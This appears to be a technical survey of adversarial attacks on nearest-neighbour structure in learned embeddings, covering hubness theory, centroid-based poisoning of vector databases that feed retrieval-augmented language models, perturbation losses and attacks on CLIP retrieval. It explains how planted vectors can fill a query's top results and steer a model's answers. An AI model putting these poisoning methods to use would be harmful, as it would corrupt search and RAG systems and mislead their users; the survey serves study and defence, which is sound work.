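# Adversarial attacks on nearest-neighbour structure in learned embeddings

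## Neighbourhood graphs over embeddings and what it means to attack them

Many computer systems compare images, texts or recordings by turning each one into a list of numbers and checking which lists are close together. An adversarial attack on nearest-neighbour structure deliberately changes which items end up close to each other. This differs from the more familiar attack on a classifier, which alters a photograph until the model gives it the wrong label. A photograph can keep its correct label and still end up with the wrong neighbours, which is enough to cause errors in search engines, face-matching systems and clustering programs because they rely on those neighbours.

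Few published attacks target the whole neighbour graph. Most target some part of it: the distance between two items, the ranking for a query, one item that appears in many neighbour lists, a few planted database entries, or a cluster.

### Embeddings, distances and the graph

An encoder is a trained model that maps an input to a vector, called the input's embedding. Many encoders learn by contrastive training, which pulls the embeddings of matching inputs (such as a picture of a car and the caption "Cars") together and pushes the embeddings of unrelated inputs apart. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (Zhang, Suya and colleagues, 2024) uses encoders that put text, images and audio into one shared space, where a typed phrase can have a sound clip as its nearest neighbour.

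Which points count as nearest depends on the distance used. Euclidean distance is the straight-line length, √Σ(uᵢ − vᵢ)². Cosine similarity, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), depends only on the angle between two vectors, and cosine distance is one minus that similarity. The two distances can rank neighbours differently. For example, (10, 0) is closer to (1, 0) than (1, 1) is by cosine distance, because it lies in the same direction, but (1, 1) is closer by Euclidean distance. For vectors of length one, ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2cos(u, v), so both distances put the neighbours in the same order.

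Now choose a number k and draw an arrow from each embedding to the k others closest to it. The result is the k-nearest-neighbour graph, or k-NN graph. It has arrows and not plain lines because, as von Luxburg (2007), in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, points out, the relation is not symmetric. An isolated point always has a nearest neighbour, but that neighbour usually has closer company. Anyone who needs an undirected graph can link two points if either arrow exists, or only if both do, and the stricter rule gives the mutual k-NN graph. (The name has a near-double: in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025), "mutual k-nearest neighbors" is a score for how far two models agree about who is near whom.)

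Every point sends out exactly k arrows, but the number it receives, its in-degree, can vary enormously. In *Hubs in Space*, Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) call this number the k-occurrence and call a point with a very high count a hub. Antihubs appear in few or no neighbour lists. Natural hubs arise from ordinary data, especially high-dimensional data, while adversarial hubs are made deliberately. Since the total number of arrows is fixed at k per point, the average in-degree is always k, and the extra arrows a hub receives leave fewer for the other points.

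### What systems build on it

Search is the most direct use. A vector database stores embeddings and returns the entries closest to a query. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps. An encoder converts the query to a vector, an index finds the k nearest stored vectors, and the storage layer supplies the matching records. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model then answers from the retrieved passages, so anyone who controls the neighbours can influence the answer.

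Comparing a query with every stored vector takes too long in a very large collection, so large systems use approximate search. *Efficient and robust approximate nearest neighbor search using Hierarchical Navigable Small World* (Malkov and Yashunin, 2016) introduced the best-known method, HNSW, which links stored vectors to nearby ones in a stack of layers. Every vector is in the bottom layer. A random draw sets each one's highest layer, with exponentially lower odds for higher layers, so the upper layers are sparse. A search starts in the top layer, moves through neighbours that are successively closer to the query, then drops a layer and repeats.

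This index is close but not identical to the k-NN graph. *Poisoning the Neighborhood* (2026) lists Azure AI Search, Amazon OpenSearch Service, Elasticsearch and MongoDB Vector Search as products that use HNSW, and explains that HNSW construction chooses a vector's links for diversity as well as closeness. The search also computes similarity only for the entries it reaches. An attacker's planted entry could therefore be a query's true nearest neighbour and still not be returned.

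Hubs may even help such an index to work. Munyampirwa, Lakshman and Coleman (2024), in *Down with the Hierarchy*, built indexes for 13 benchmark datasets of 1 million to 100 million vectors, and found that on high-dimensional data a flat graph was about as fast and as accurate as one with the upper layers. They hypothesise, with supporting measurements, that hubs already form a well-connected "highway" for the early steps of a search. If so, deleting every hub to stop an attack might also damage the search.

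Verification needs only one distance. *Beyond Decision Boundaries* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attacks a system that tests whether the same person made two marks on ballots. The system rescales the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, converts it to a probability and compares that with a threshold. The result doesn't depend on how many other marks lie closer. In graph terms, the system checks one possible edge of what von Luxburg calls an ε-neighbourhood graph, which links all pairs closer than a fixed distance ε.

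Clustering, by contrast, can depend on the graph as a whole. Spectral clustering, in von Luxburg's account, starts from an undirected similarity graph with a matrix W of edge weights and forms L = D − W, where the diagonal matrix D holds each point's total edge weight. The eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues become new coordinates for the points, which k-means then groups. L has one zero eigenvalue for each disconnected piece of the graph. Adding a link between two pieces removes one of these zero eigenvalues, so it is an obvious attack to try.

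A k-NN classifier also uses neighbours directly for prediction, giving a new point the most common label among its k closest training points. Vartanian, Rosenbaum and Alfeld (2022), in *Training-Time Attacks against k-Nearest Neighbors*, treat this classifier as the standard case for everything that relies on neighbour graphs, and argue that an attacker who can change its predictions can also change the graph. If planted training points change a prediction, the list of neighbours must have changed, but the list can change completely without affecting the prediction if the new neighbours have the label already predicted.

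### Moving points and adding points

An attacker can move one point, move many, or add a new one. Simple counting is enough to work out how each change can affect the neighbour lists.

When one point moves, its own neighbour list can change completely. Every other list changes by at most one entry, because the moved point can only enter or leave it. When many points move, every list can change completely, but if every embedding shifts by the same vector, all distances and therefore all lists stay the same. Zhao and colleagues come close to the case where many points move, since they train a second network that produces a perturbation for any input in a single pass, and they apply it to both members of each pair.

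A planted point can push at most one old member off any neighbour list, but it can do so on every list at once. Studies differ in how freely the attacker can place the point. Li and colleagues insert vectors directly, anywhere in the embedding space. Zhang and colleagues have to submit an image or a sound, and the encoder determines its position, so they alter an item of their choice before adding it to the collection. Vartanian and colleagues give the example of someone who slips manufactured photographs into a face-recognition database so that the system identifies her as another person.

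A perturbation attack makes a small change to an input after the encoder has been trained, and a budget sets how large that change can be. An L∞ budget limits the change to any single pixel or sound sample to ε, while an L2 budget limits the length of the whole change taken as a vector. Zhang and colleagues set ε at 16/255 of the brightness range for images, and Zhao and colleagues impose both kinds of limit together. These budgets limit only the change to the input. How far the embedding moves depends on the encoder, and a change that a viewer barely notices may move it a long way. For planted entries, the budget is the number of entries, often stated as a share of the database.

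The standard way to choose a perturbation within a given budget is projected gradient descent (PGD). At each step, the attacker moves the input in the direction that most improves the attack's objective, then projects the result back onto the set of inputs the budget allows.

That direction comes from the model's gradients, which an attacker can compute only by seeing the model's parameters (white-box access). A black-box attacker has to query the system repeatedly, or build the attack on a substitute model and hope that it transfers. Zhang and colleagues defend the white-box assumption by arguing that many systems use public encoders and that security should not depend on secrecy anyway. Zhao and colleagues combine the two kinds of access by training their network with full access to the victim's gradients, then attacking without that access.

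Attacks also differ in how much of the data the attacker is assumed to know. Vartanian and colleagues assume the attacker knows the whole training set, while Li and colleagues consider attackers ranging from someone who can export the entire database to someone who only tampers with a public dataset before the victim downloads it.

Poisoning is the insertion of harmful items into training data or stored data. In a vector database it takes effect without retraining, because a new entry can appear among a query's nearest neighbours as soon as it is indexed. An adaptive attack is designed to get around a defence the attacker knows about, which makes it a much harder test of that defence than an attack designed without that knowledge.

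Attacks on a graph supplied as data, such as a social network, are a different problem. There the attacker adds or deletes edges directly, as in *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning* (Bojchevski and Günnemann, 2019). In a k-NN graph, the positions of the embeddings determine each edge.

### Measuring the damage

Neighbourhood overlap is the share of a point's k nearest neighbours that remain its neighbours after the attack. Averaged over N points it is

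(1/N) Σᵢ |Nₖ(i) ∩ N′ₖ(i)| / k,

where Nₖ(i) is the list of point i before and N′ₖ(i) the list after. The formula did not begin as a measure of attacks. *Do Neural Network Cross-Modal Mappings Really Bridge Modalities?* (2018) applies it to two sets of paired vectors, and *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks* (2020) to two layers of one network. A close relative in the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) is Jaccard similarity, which divides the shared neighbours by all the distinct neighbours on either list. If two lists of ten share seven members, the overlap is 0.7 and the Jaccard similarity 7/13, or about 0.54, so figures of the two kinds are not comparable.

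Suppose six points lie on a line. Class A consists of a = 0, b = 1 and c = 3, and class B of d = 10, e = 11 and f = 13. A classifier assigns everything below 6.5 to class A. If an attacker moves b from 1 to 5, the nearest-neighbour graph with k = 1 changes, but the predicted labels stay the same.

| Point | Nearest neighbour before | Nearest neighbour after | In-degree before | In-degree after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
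| a | b | c | 1 | 0 |
| b | a | c | 2 | 1 |
| c | b | b | 0 | 2 |
| d | e | e | 1 | 1 |
| e | d | d | 2 | 2 |
| f | e | e | 0 | 0 |

No label changes, since 5 is still below 6.5. However, a and b now both point to c, so two of the six neighbourhoods have changed although only one point moved, and the mean overlap is 4/6. The overlap does not capture the change in in-degree, the number of points that have a given point as their nearest neighbour. The in-degree of c rose from zero to two, while that of a dropped to zero even though a did not move.

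A label can also change while the graph stays the same. If we return b to its original position and shift all six points up by 4, c moves to 7 and receives the label B, but every arrow stays where it was. A different attack leaves the original six points in place and adds a seventh at 1.5. Both b and c then point to the new point, and the mean overlap over the original six is again 4/6.

With larger k, mean overlap can stay high even under a severe attack. If k = 10 and one planted item enters every list, its in-degree equals the number of original points, the maximum possible, but each list keeps nine of its ten old members, so the mean overlap is still 0.9. Change in in-degree is the better measure for hubs. Radovanović and colleagues also describe a whole dataset by the skewness of its in-degrees, E[(Nₖ − μ)³]/σ³, where Nₖ here is the in-degree and μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation.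 The skewness is zero for a symmetric distribution and rises as a few points reach much higher in-degrees than the rest.

Studies of search usually examine the results that queries return. An item's rank is its position in the list sorted by closeness to the query, and its median rank over many queries gives its typical position. Recall@k ordinarily means the share of relevant items that appear in the top k results, but for an adversarial hub it means the share of queries whose top k results include the hub. Zhang and colleagues note that both kinds of recall can be high at once when k is above one, because a single hub takes one place and leaves the other k − 1 to clean items.

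For attacks with many planted entries, Li and colleagues define malicious occupancy at k (MO@k) as the average share of the top k results that planted items take up. A single planted item can never push MO@10 above 10%, even if it appears for every query. They also report an attack success rate, the share of queries with at least one planted item in the top k, which can differ widely from MO@k. With two queries of ten results each, both measures are 50% if planted items fill one list and the other is clean. If each list contains five planted items, MO@10 is still 50% but the success rate is 100%. Their third measure, "first poisoned rank" (FPR), is the average rank of the first planted item over the queries that return one. Elsewhere, FPR stands for false-positive rate, the share of harmless items that a detector flags.

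## What can be proved about the stability of nearest neighbours

### How far a point can move

The simplest guarantee comes from the triangle inequality. If a query moves a distance r through the embedding space, its distance to any stored point changes by at most r. Write dₖ for the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour and dₖ₊₁ for the distance to the next one out. After the move, the old top k all lie within dₖ + r, and every other point lies at least dₖ₊₁ − r away. The same k points therefore stay on the list as long as

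r < (dₖ₊₁ − dₖ) / 2.

If every stored point can also move by up to r, each distance can change by up to 2r, and the safe radius drops to a quarter of the gap. With distances of 0.80 and 0.82, the safe radius is just under 0.01 if only the query moves and just under 0.005 if the stored points move too.

These limits are exact in the worst case. If the k-th neighbour is 0.80 to the left of the query and the next one is 0.82 to the right, moving the query 0.01 to the right produces a tie. Most steps change the ranking less. For example, if the query and the stored points all lie in a flat sheet and the query moves a distance h perpendicular to it, every squared distance grows by h², by Pythagoras' theorem, so the ranking stays the same however large h is.

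The guarantee covers which points are on the list but not their order. For a whole graph, the smallest gap in the data determines the radius. In a collection of a million embeddings, some point will almost certainly have two nearly tied candidates for the last place on its list, so the radius for the whole graph can be tiny even if most lists are stable.

The radius applies to the embedding, but an attacker changes the input. To convert the radius into a bound on input changes, a defender needs a Lipschitz constant for the encoder, a number Λ such that an input change of size s moves the embedding by at most Λs. Changes to the query's input are then safe up to size (dₖ₊₁ − dₖ)/(2Λ). Without a usable Λ, the gap gives no guarantee about changes to pixels or words.

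Planting a new point can change a neighbour list without moving any existing point. The new point enters a list whenever it is closer than dₖ, regardless of the gap. If each existing point is surrounded by a ball that reaches to its k-th nearest neighbour, the new point joins the list of every point whose ball contains it. Its in-degree is therefore the number of balls that contain it.

### Why the centre wins

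With k = 1 and ten points at 0, 1, 2, ..., 9 on a line, the ball around each point has radius 1. A new point at the mean, 4.5, lies inside only the balls around 4 and 5, so it becomes the nearest neighbour of those two points.

Any two of four unit vectors at right angles to one another are √2, or about 1.414, apart. Their mean, (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), is √(1 − ¼), or about 0.866, from each of them, so a point added there becomes the nearest neighbour of all four.

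The mean has an advantage in both examples. For any n points with mean c, the average squared distance from xᵢ to all the points (counting itself at distance zero) is

‖xᵢ − c‖² + V,

where V is the average squared distance of the points from c. The mean is therefore always closer to xᵢ than a typical point is, by V in squared distance. On the line, the point at 0 has a squared distance of 20.25 to the mean and an average of 28.5 to the points. But its nearest neighbour is far from typical, since it sits only 1 away. The orthogonal vectors are all equally far apart, so the nearest neighbour has no such lead over the typical point. High-dimensional data tend towards this second situation, in which distances bunch together and the nearest point is almost as far away as the average one.

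Geometry also limits how many points can share the same nearest neighbour. Radovanović and colleagues explain that a point can be the single nearest neighbour of at most 2 others in one dimension, 5 in two and 11 in three, and that known bounds on this maximum grow exponentially with the dimension. The point planted on the line had already reached its limit of 2, but in the hundreds of dimensions that text encoders use, the limit has no practical effect.

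### Hubs without an attacker

Ordinary data show a weaker form of the same effect. Radovanović and colleagues generated 10,000 random points with independent standard normal coordinates and computed their in-degrees for k = 5. The skewness of the in-degrees rose from 0.118 in 3 dimensions, where the neighbour graph looked much like a random graph, to 2.055 in 20 dimensions and 19.210 in 100. For points spread uniformly over a cube, it rose less steeply, from 0.121 to 5.445. The hubs were the points nearest the mean. For the normal data, the rank correlation between a point's in-degree and its distance from the mean was −0.053 in 3 dimensions and −0.874 in 100.

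Their main theorem explains part of this. In d-dimensional standard normal data, the distance from the centre averages about √d, while its standard deviation settles near 0.71 however large d becomes. Some points will always be a little closer in than others. Take one point c₁ standard deviations from the average distance and another c₂ standard deviations from it, with c₁ < c₂ ≤ 0, so that the first is closer to the centre. Let Δ(d) be the amount by which the first point's mean distance to the rest of the data is smaller. The theorem states that, above some dimension d₀,

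Δ(d + 2) > Δ(d) > 0.

With c₁ = −2 and c₂ = 0, Radovanović and colleagues' formula for the mean distance gives a Δ of about 0.59 in 3 dimensions and 0.96 in 100. A point in the same relative position gets a larger advantage just because there are more dimensions. This result concerns average distances, however, and they leave the formal link to skewed in-degrees for future work.

A theorem adapted from Newman and Rinott (1985) covers in-degree, but only in the limit. It assumes independent, identically distributed coordinates and a distance that adds up one contribution per coordinate. Let β be the correlation between the contributions to a point's distances from two other points. Let k = 1, and let the dimension go to infinity first, then the number of points. If β is positive, some positions are more central than others, and the in-degree of any given point tends to zero in distribution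 while its variance tends to infinity. Nearly every point is then no other point's nearest neighbour, and a very small number of hubs are the nearest neighbours of the rest. If β is zero, the in-degrees follow a Poisson distribution with mean 1 and there is no hubness. Taking the limits in the opposite order also removes the hubs in every setting studied, so hubness depends on the number of dimensions relative to the amount of data.

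The case without a centre is relevant to search engines that use cosine similarity. Normally distributed data with mean zero produced no hubs under cosine distance, because no direction was more central than any other.

In real data, features depend on one another and points form clusters. Across 50 real datasets, skewness correlated more strongly with estimated intrinsic dimension, the number of dimensions the data really fill (0.80), than with the number of features (0.62). To check this, Radovanović and colleagues shuffled the values within each feature, which destroys the dependencies and raises the intrinsic dimension to the full number of features. In one dataset with 216 features and an intrinsic dimension of about 8.5, shuffling raised the skewness from 0.826 to 5.493. The hubs in that dataset had almost no relation to the overall mean (a correlation of −0.113), but they tended to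 lie close to the means of their own clusters (−0.688).

Natural hubs never get very near the centre, because in high dimensions almost no data points lie there. In the 100-dimensional normal example, a typical point is about 10 from the centre, and the favoured point, two standard deviations closer, is still 8.6 away. An attacker can plant a point at the exact centre, where it is on average about 10 from the rest of the data, compared with 13.1 for the favoured point and 14.1 for a typical one. The planted point is therefore a far stronger hub than the data would be likely to produce on their own.

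### The centroid theorem

The Black-Hole Attack of Li and colleagues does exactly this, by planting vectors at the mean, or centroid, of the stored ones. Their Theorem 5.3 gives a condition under which it must work. Suppose that n stored vectors are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with covariance matrix Σ, and let c be their centroid. The theorem uses the total variance m₁ = tr(Σ), the quantity m₂ = tr(Σ²), and the largest eigenvalue L of Σ, which is the variance in the most spread-out direction. For a chosen failure probability δ, set t₁ = log(2/δ) and t₂ = log(2(n − 1)/δ). If

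2(m₁ − 2√(m₂t₂)) > (1 − 1/n)(m₁ + 2√(m₂t₁) + 2Lt₁),

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, a given stored vector xᵢ is closer to c than to any other stored vector.

The proof first bounds the distance from xᵢ to the centroid c from above. The difference xᵢ − c is Gaussian with covariance (1 − 1/n)Σ, and a standard tail bound shows that its squared length exceeds the right-hand side with probability at most δ/2. The proof then bounds the distances from xᵢ to the other vectors from below. Each difference xᵢ − xⱼ has covariance 2Σ, since it combines the randomness of two independent vectors. Summing the tail bound over the n − 1 other vectors shows that the probability of any squared distance falling below the left-hand side is at most δ/2. If the lower bound is above the upper bound, the centroid is therefore closer to xᵢ than every other vector, except with probability at most δ. The centroid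 is closer mainly because of the factor of 2 in the covariance of xᵢ − xⱼ, which has no counterpart in xᵢ − c because the centroid has almost no random displacement of its own.

Li and colleagues restate the condition roughly in terms of two numbers. The effective dimension m₁²/m₂ measures how many directions carry substantial variance, and should be large compared with log(n/δ). The effective rank m₁/L measures how far the variance spreads beyond the single strongest direction, and should be large compared with log(1/δ). Both equal d if all d directions have equal variance, but they can be much smaller. For example, a distribution with variance 100 in one direction and 1 in each of a hundred others has 101 dimensions, but an effective dimension of about 4 and an effective rank of 2.

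The exact condition is easy to test for an isotropic Gaussian, in which every direction has variance 1. Here are both sides of the condition for n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05.

| Dimensions | Left side | Right side | Condition | Simulations by Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −21.2 | 29.5 | fails | centroid almost never wins |
| 100 | 69.8 | 145.6 | fails | centroid already dominates |
| 1,000 | 1,588 | 1,128 | holds | probability of winning reaches 1.0 |

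The condition first holds at about 299 dimensions. It is sufficient but not necessary, since the simulations show strong hubs at 100 dimensions, where it fails. A rough calculation shows why the attack starts to work in far fewer dimensions than the theorem requires. A typical point has a squared distance of about d to the centroid. Its squared distance to a random other point averages 2d, with a standard deviation of √(6d). For another point to be closer than the centroid, its squared distance must therefore be at least √(d/6) standard deviations below the average. In 10 dimensions that is only 1.3, and many of the 999 other points are that close. In 100 dimensions it is 4.1, which is rare even among 999 points. The theorem requires more dimensions because it has to allow for the worst case at each step.

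The guarantee also covers only one fixed stored vector. With δ = 0.05, the centroid is therefore the nearest neighbour of at least 95% of the stored vectors on average. A guarantee for all 1,000 at once requires replacing δ with δ/1,000. At 1,000 dimensions the condition still holds, with the left side about 1,471 and the right side about 1,226.

Search queries are usually not stored vectors, but the same proof works for a fresh query from the same Gaussian, with 1 + 1/n in place of 1 − 1/n. If several planted vectors sit extremely close to the centroid, they should all be closer to the query than the real entries are, so ten of them could fill the top ten.

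### Cosine distance and clusters

For cosine distance, Li and colleagues scale every stored vector to length one. Let s be the length of the mean of these unit vectors, h the unit vector in the direction of that mean, and ηᵢ the cosine between xᵢ and h. The average cosine between xᵢ and all the stored vectors, itself included, is exactly sηᵢ. A vector planted at h therefore beats the average stored vector by

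ηᵢ − sηᵢ = (1 − s)ηᵢ.

In the example with four orthogonal vectors, s and ηᵢ are both 0.5 and the advantage is 0.25. Li and colleagues then estimate how many stored vectors could be far enough above average to overtake h. They conclude that if the effective rank of the unit vectors is large enough compared with log(n/(εδ)) and the advantage is bounded away from zero, then with probability at least 1 − δ, h is the nearest neighbour of at least a fraction 1 − ε of the points. This step relies on a Gaussian approximation to the tail of the cosines, so the result is weaker than the Euclidean theorem.

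The advantage disappears at both extremes. If the vectors point evenly in all directions, s and the typical ηᵢ are close to zero, which agrees with Radovanović and colleagues, who found no hubs in this case. If the vectors all point almost the same way, s is close to one. The average of ηᵢ over the stored vectors is s, so the average advantage is s(1 − s), which cannot exceed 0.25. On HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, Li and colleagues measured an average advantage of 0.23 or 0.24 for three text encoders, close to the worst possible case.

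The Gaussian assumption is harder to defend. For an isotropic Gaussian in 768 dimensions, the Euclidean condition still holds with 100,000 stored vectors. But when Li and colleagues embedded HotpotQA documents with encoders of 384, 768 and 1,024 dimensions, the probability that the global centroid ranked above every stored vector was high in small databases and fell as the database grew to 100,000. Real embeddings evidently form separate clusters by topic rather than spreading evenly around one centre, so the overall mean may lie in a region that no topic occupies.

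They address this by giving each cluster its own planted vector, the cluster's centroid. Within a cluster, the data should look more like a single Gaussian, and there are fewer competing vectors. With clusters of about 100 vectors, the centroid was closer to the query than any competing vector with a probability above 0.84 under Euclidean distance and above 0.74 under cosine distance, at every database size they tried. Results were similar for independently drawn queries. On artificial mixtures with 100 points per Gaussian, the probability levelled off at roughly 0.6 to 0.7 as the total number of points grew.

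The theorem doesn't cover this extension, which rests on an argument backed by measurements. The clustering algorithm chooses the groups based on the data, so the members of a group are no longer independent draws from one Gaussian, and a point near the edge of its cluster may have its nearest neighbour in the next one. Planting one vector for every 100 stored ones also already enlarges the database by 1%. Smaller clusters would make each centroid more likely to be the nearest neighbour of the points in its cluster, but the attacker would have to plant more centroids.

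### Dimension and small changes

Dimension also affects attacks that move existing points. According to *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019), Amsaleg and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the robustness of k-NN classification is linked to the intrinsic dimension of the data.

The safe radius suggests why such a link should exist. Suppose the number of points within distance r of a query grows in proportion to rᵐ, where m is the local intrinsic dimensionality around it. The ratio dₖ₊₁/dₖ is then ((k + 1)/k) to the power 1/m. For k = 10 and m = 5, the eleventh neighbour is 1.9% further away than the tenth, and the query can safely move by about 1% of dₖ. For m = 50, those figures fall to 0.19% and about 0.1%. More distant points also become relatively closer. The thousandth neighbour is 2.5 times as far away as the tenth when m = 5, but only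 about 10% further when m = 50. Real distances are less regular, but in general an attacker has to cover less distance, relative to dₖ, to replace a neighbour as the intrinsic dimension rises.

The theory about input dimension is weaker. Several theorems use concentration of measure: in many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to any set that fills half the space. If each class of images were spread smoothly enough over the cube of possible pixel values, nearly every image would lie close to the boundary of its class. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) tests this assumption on photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and synthetic images that a classifier had to trace to their generators. It fits a box around each class and writes the box's volume as e to the power −λn,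 where n is the number of pixel values. For the seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96. The classes occupy such a small part of the cube that the theoretical lower bound on the probability of an adversarial example falls below zero, which makes it uninformative for these images.

The attacks still became easier as resolution increased, at least by one measure. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks on versions of the same images between 64 and 400 pixels wide, then looked for the smallest change to an image that altered the predicted label. For the most robust network at each size, they measured the mean squared change per pixel value needed to alter the label on 90% of the images. As resolution increased, this value fell by a factor of about 6 for the food images and more than 20 for the synthetic images.

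However, the larger images have 39 times as many values. The total L2 length of the change, found by multiplying the reported error by the number of values and taking the square root, rose from about 2.0 to 5.2 for food and from 0.93 to 1.22 for the synthetic images. Larger images were easier to attack under a per-pixel budget but harder under a fixed L2 budget.

The experiment is at most indirect evidence about neighbour graphs, because it measured labels instead of neighbours and varied the input size instead of the embedding size. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also leave open whether the trend comes from geometry and the data or from the design of neural networks.

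### Voting does not stabilise the list

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, worked out how many neighbours must vote to make a k-NN classifier robust. If k stays constant while the training set grows, the classifier has zero robustness in the limit wherever the true label is uncertain. Intuitively, examples of both labels eventually lie arbitrarily close to any point in such a region, so an arbitrarily small step can change the vote.

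For n training points in d dimensions, if k is at least of the order of √(dn log n), the region where the classifier is robust approaches that of the Bayes-optimal classifier, the best possible rule given the true probabilities. For a million points in 100 dimensions, this is about 37,000, before any constant factor. Wang and colleagues accept that this k is too large for practical use and instead propose a 1-NN classifier that uses a modified training set. They prove that, in the limit, it is more robust than ordinary 1-NN for data distributions with certain properties.

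These results concern the predicted label. Where every nearby example has the same label, a small perturbation can change the list of neighbours without changing the vote. As more data fill the region, the gap between the distances to the k-th and the next neighbour tends to shrink, and so does the radius within which the list can't change. Raising k makes the end of the list less stable, because in the calculation with rᵐ the gap relative to dₖ is roughly 1/(km).

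*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) gives evidence on the other side. It compares nearest neighbours with a network trained to resist attacks, using the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits. At a perturbation size of 0.5, a standard iterative attack reduced the network's accuracy to 0%, while nearest neighbours kept 78%. The paper also introduces an attack designed for nearest neighbours, which moves an image away from neighbours of its true class and towards those of other classes. The resulting images began to look like digits of the target class, so the change was no longer well hidden.

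Their explanation is similar to the flat-sheet example at the start of this section. Under certain assumptions, the region closest to each training point extends a long way at right angles to the data, in the directions where adversarial examples are thought to lie. But their experiment assigned labels using distances between images. In an embedding system, the attacker changes the encoder's input, and the encoder may turn a meaningless change in pixels into a movement along the data, from one group of embeddings to another.

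### Optimal poisoning is hard to compute

Vartanian and colleagues consider an attacker who adds labelled points to the training set of a k-NN classifier so that as many chosen targets as possible receive the attacker's label. They prove that the optimal attack is NP-hard to compute, even for k = 1 and a single added point. A polynomial-time algorithm that solved every case of this problem would therefore make every problem in the class NP solvable in polynomial time, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

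In the simplest case, none of the existing training points has the label the attacker wants. A target then changes its label exactly when the new point becomes its nearest neighbour. So the attacker looks for the position that lies in the most balls, where each ball is centred on a target and reaches to that target's nearest existing training point. The same theorem therefore applies to finding the adversarial hub with the highest Recall@1.

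The proof shows that a method that always finds the deepest overlap among balls could also solve the maximum independent set problem, which is known to be hard. That problem is to find the largest set of vertices in a graph such that no two share an edge. Vartanian and colleagues give each vertex its own dimension and its own ball. For each edge they add a ball that overlaps each of its two vertices' balls, but no point lies in all three. They count each edge ball as many times as there are vertices, so missing one always lowers the total by more than extra vertex balls could raise it. The deepest overlap therefore lies in every edge ball, so it can't lie in the balls of two vertices that share an edge, and the vertices whose balls contain it form a largest independent set.

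NP-hardness gives a defender very little protection, because it concerns finding the exact optimum in the hardest cases, which the proof constructs by adding a new dimension for every vertex. Where the centroid theorem applies, an attacker can find a position inside nearly all the balls by computing an average. An attacker can also settle for a good position instead of the best one. Vartanian and colleagues provide an algorithm that keeps improving its answer for as long as it runs, and a greedy method that places several points by repeating the single-point attack. They prove a bound for the greedy method that depends on k but not on the number of points added, and they found k-NN vulnerable on both synthetic and real data.

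Reducing the dimension of the data hindered the attacker more than the difficulty of the computation did. On MNIST, Vartanian and colleagues compressed the data with principal component analysis, which keeps only the directions of greatest variance. This cut the attacker's average effectiveness by as much as 26%, while the classifier's error rose by less than 1%. Compression may have to go far to remove hubs, though. Radovanović and colleagues found that the same technique left the skewness of in-degrees almost unchanged until few features remained, near the intrinsic dimension of the data. Below that point hubness dropped, but the compression could discard useful information and change which points were near each other.

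## Experiments that alter an input to change its distances and rankings

### Six losses

An attacker who wants to alter an input so that a trained encoder places it differently needs a loss, a number that falls as the attack gets closer to its goal. Projected gradient descent or a similar method can then lower the loss step by step. A neighbour list can't serve as the loss directly because it changes in jumps. Most tiny changes to an input leave the list unchanged, so the gradient is zero. Attackers therefore minimise smoother functions of the distances.

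In the table below, x is the original input and x′ is the altered one. A prime on any other letter also marks an altered input. The embedding of x is f(x), the distance between the embeddings of x and y is d(x, y), and their cosine similarity is s(x, y). [t]₊ equals t if t is positive and zero otherwise. Losses lower in the table involve more of the neighbourhood.

| What the attacker wants to control | Loss to minimise |
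|---|---|
| How far one embedding moves | −d(x′, x) |
| Where it ends up, given a guide input g | ‖f(x′) − f(g)‖² |
| Whether a pair A, B looks similar | s(A′, B′) for a matching pair, −s(A′, B′) for any other |
| The rank of a candidate c for a query q | Σ [d(q, c′) − d(q, x)]₊ over all stored items x |
| The order of candidates c₁, ..., cₖ for a query q | Σ [d(q′, cᵢ) − d(q′, cⱼ)]₊ over all i < j |
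| The whole neighbour list of x | −Σ pⱼ log(pⱼ/p′ⱼ), where p and p′ are softened versions of the list before and after |

The first loss does not depend on the neighbours. An attack that moved every embedding by the same vector could produce very large displacements without changing the Euclidean k-NN graph. Such a shift can change the nearest neighbours under cosine similarity. For example, suppose a = (1, 0), b = (2, 0) and c = (1, 0.5). The nearest neighbour of a is b, which lies in the same direction. Adding (−1, 1) to all three points gives (0, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 1.5), and the nearest neighbour of a becomes c, which now lies in the same direction as a.

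The Euclidean graph is also safe only if everything moves together. Suppose a search engine compares text queries with stored images, and an attacker shifts every image embedding by a vector v but leaves the texts alone. The neighbour graph among the images doesn't change. However, the squared distance from a text at t to an image at x changes by

2v · (x − t) + ‖v‖².

For a given text, only the term 2v · x differs between images, so images further in the direction of v drop in the ranking.

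### Moving an embedding away from its old position

Displacement can therefore do a lot of damage when the attacker alters one side of a comparison. Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, attacked CLIP, an encoder that puts images and captions into one space, without using any captions or labels to build the attack. One part of their loss pushes the image's embedding away from its original position. The other part targets attention, the weights that determine how much each patch of an image draws on the other patches inside the network. It multiplies the old and new weights in the last layer entry by entry and adds up the products. Minimising this sum shifts attention towards patches that previously received little. (As printed, their formula would minimise the distance between the old and new embeddings, which would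 hold the embedding in place, but their explanation makes clear that they want that distance to grow.)

The attack altered every image in two test collections, COCO and Flickr30K, by at most 2/255 per pixel value. With only the embedding part of the loss, the correct caption was missing from the top ten for 99.29% of the COCO images and 97.36% of the Flickr30K images. With only the attention part, the figures were 91.33% and 74.80%. With both, they were 99.29% and 97.66%, so adding the attention part to the embedding part made search almost no worse.

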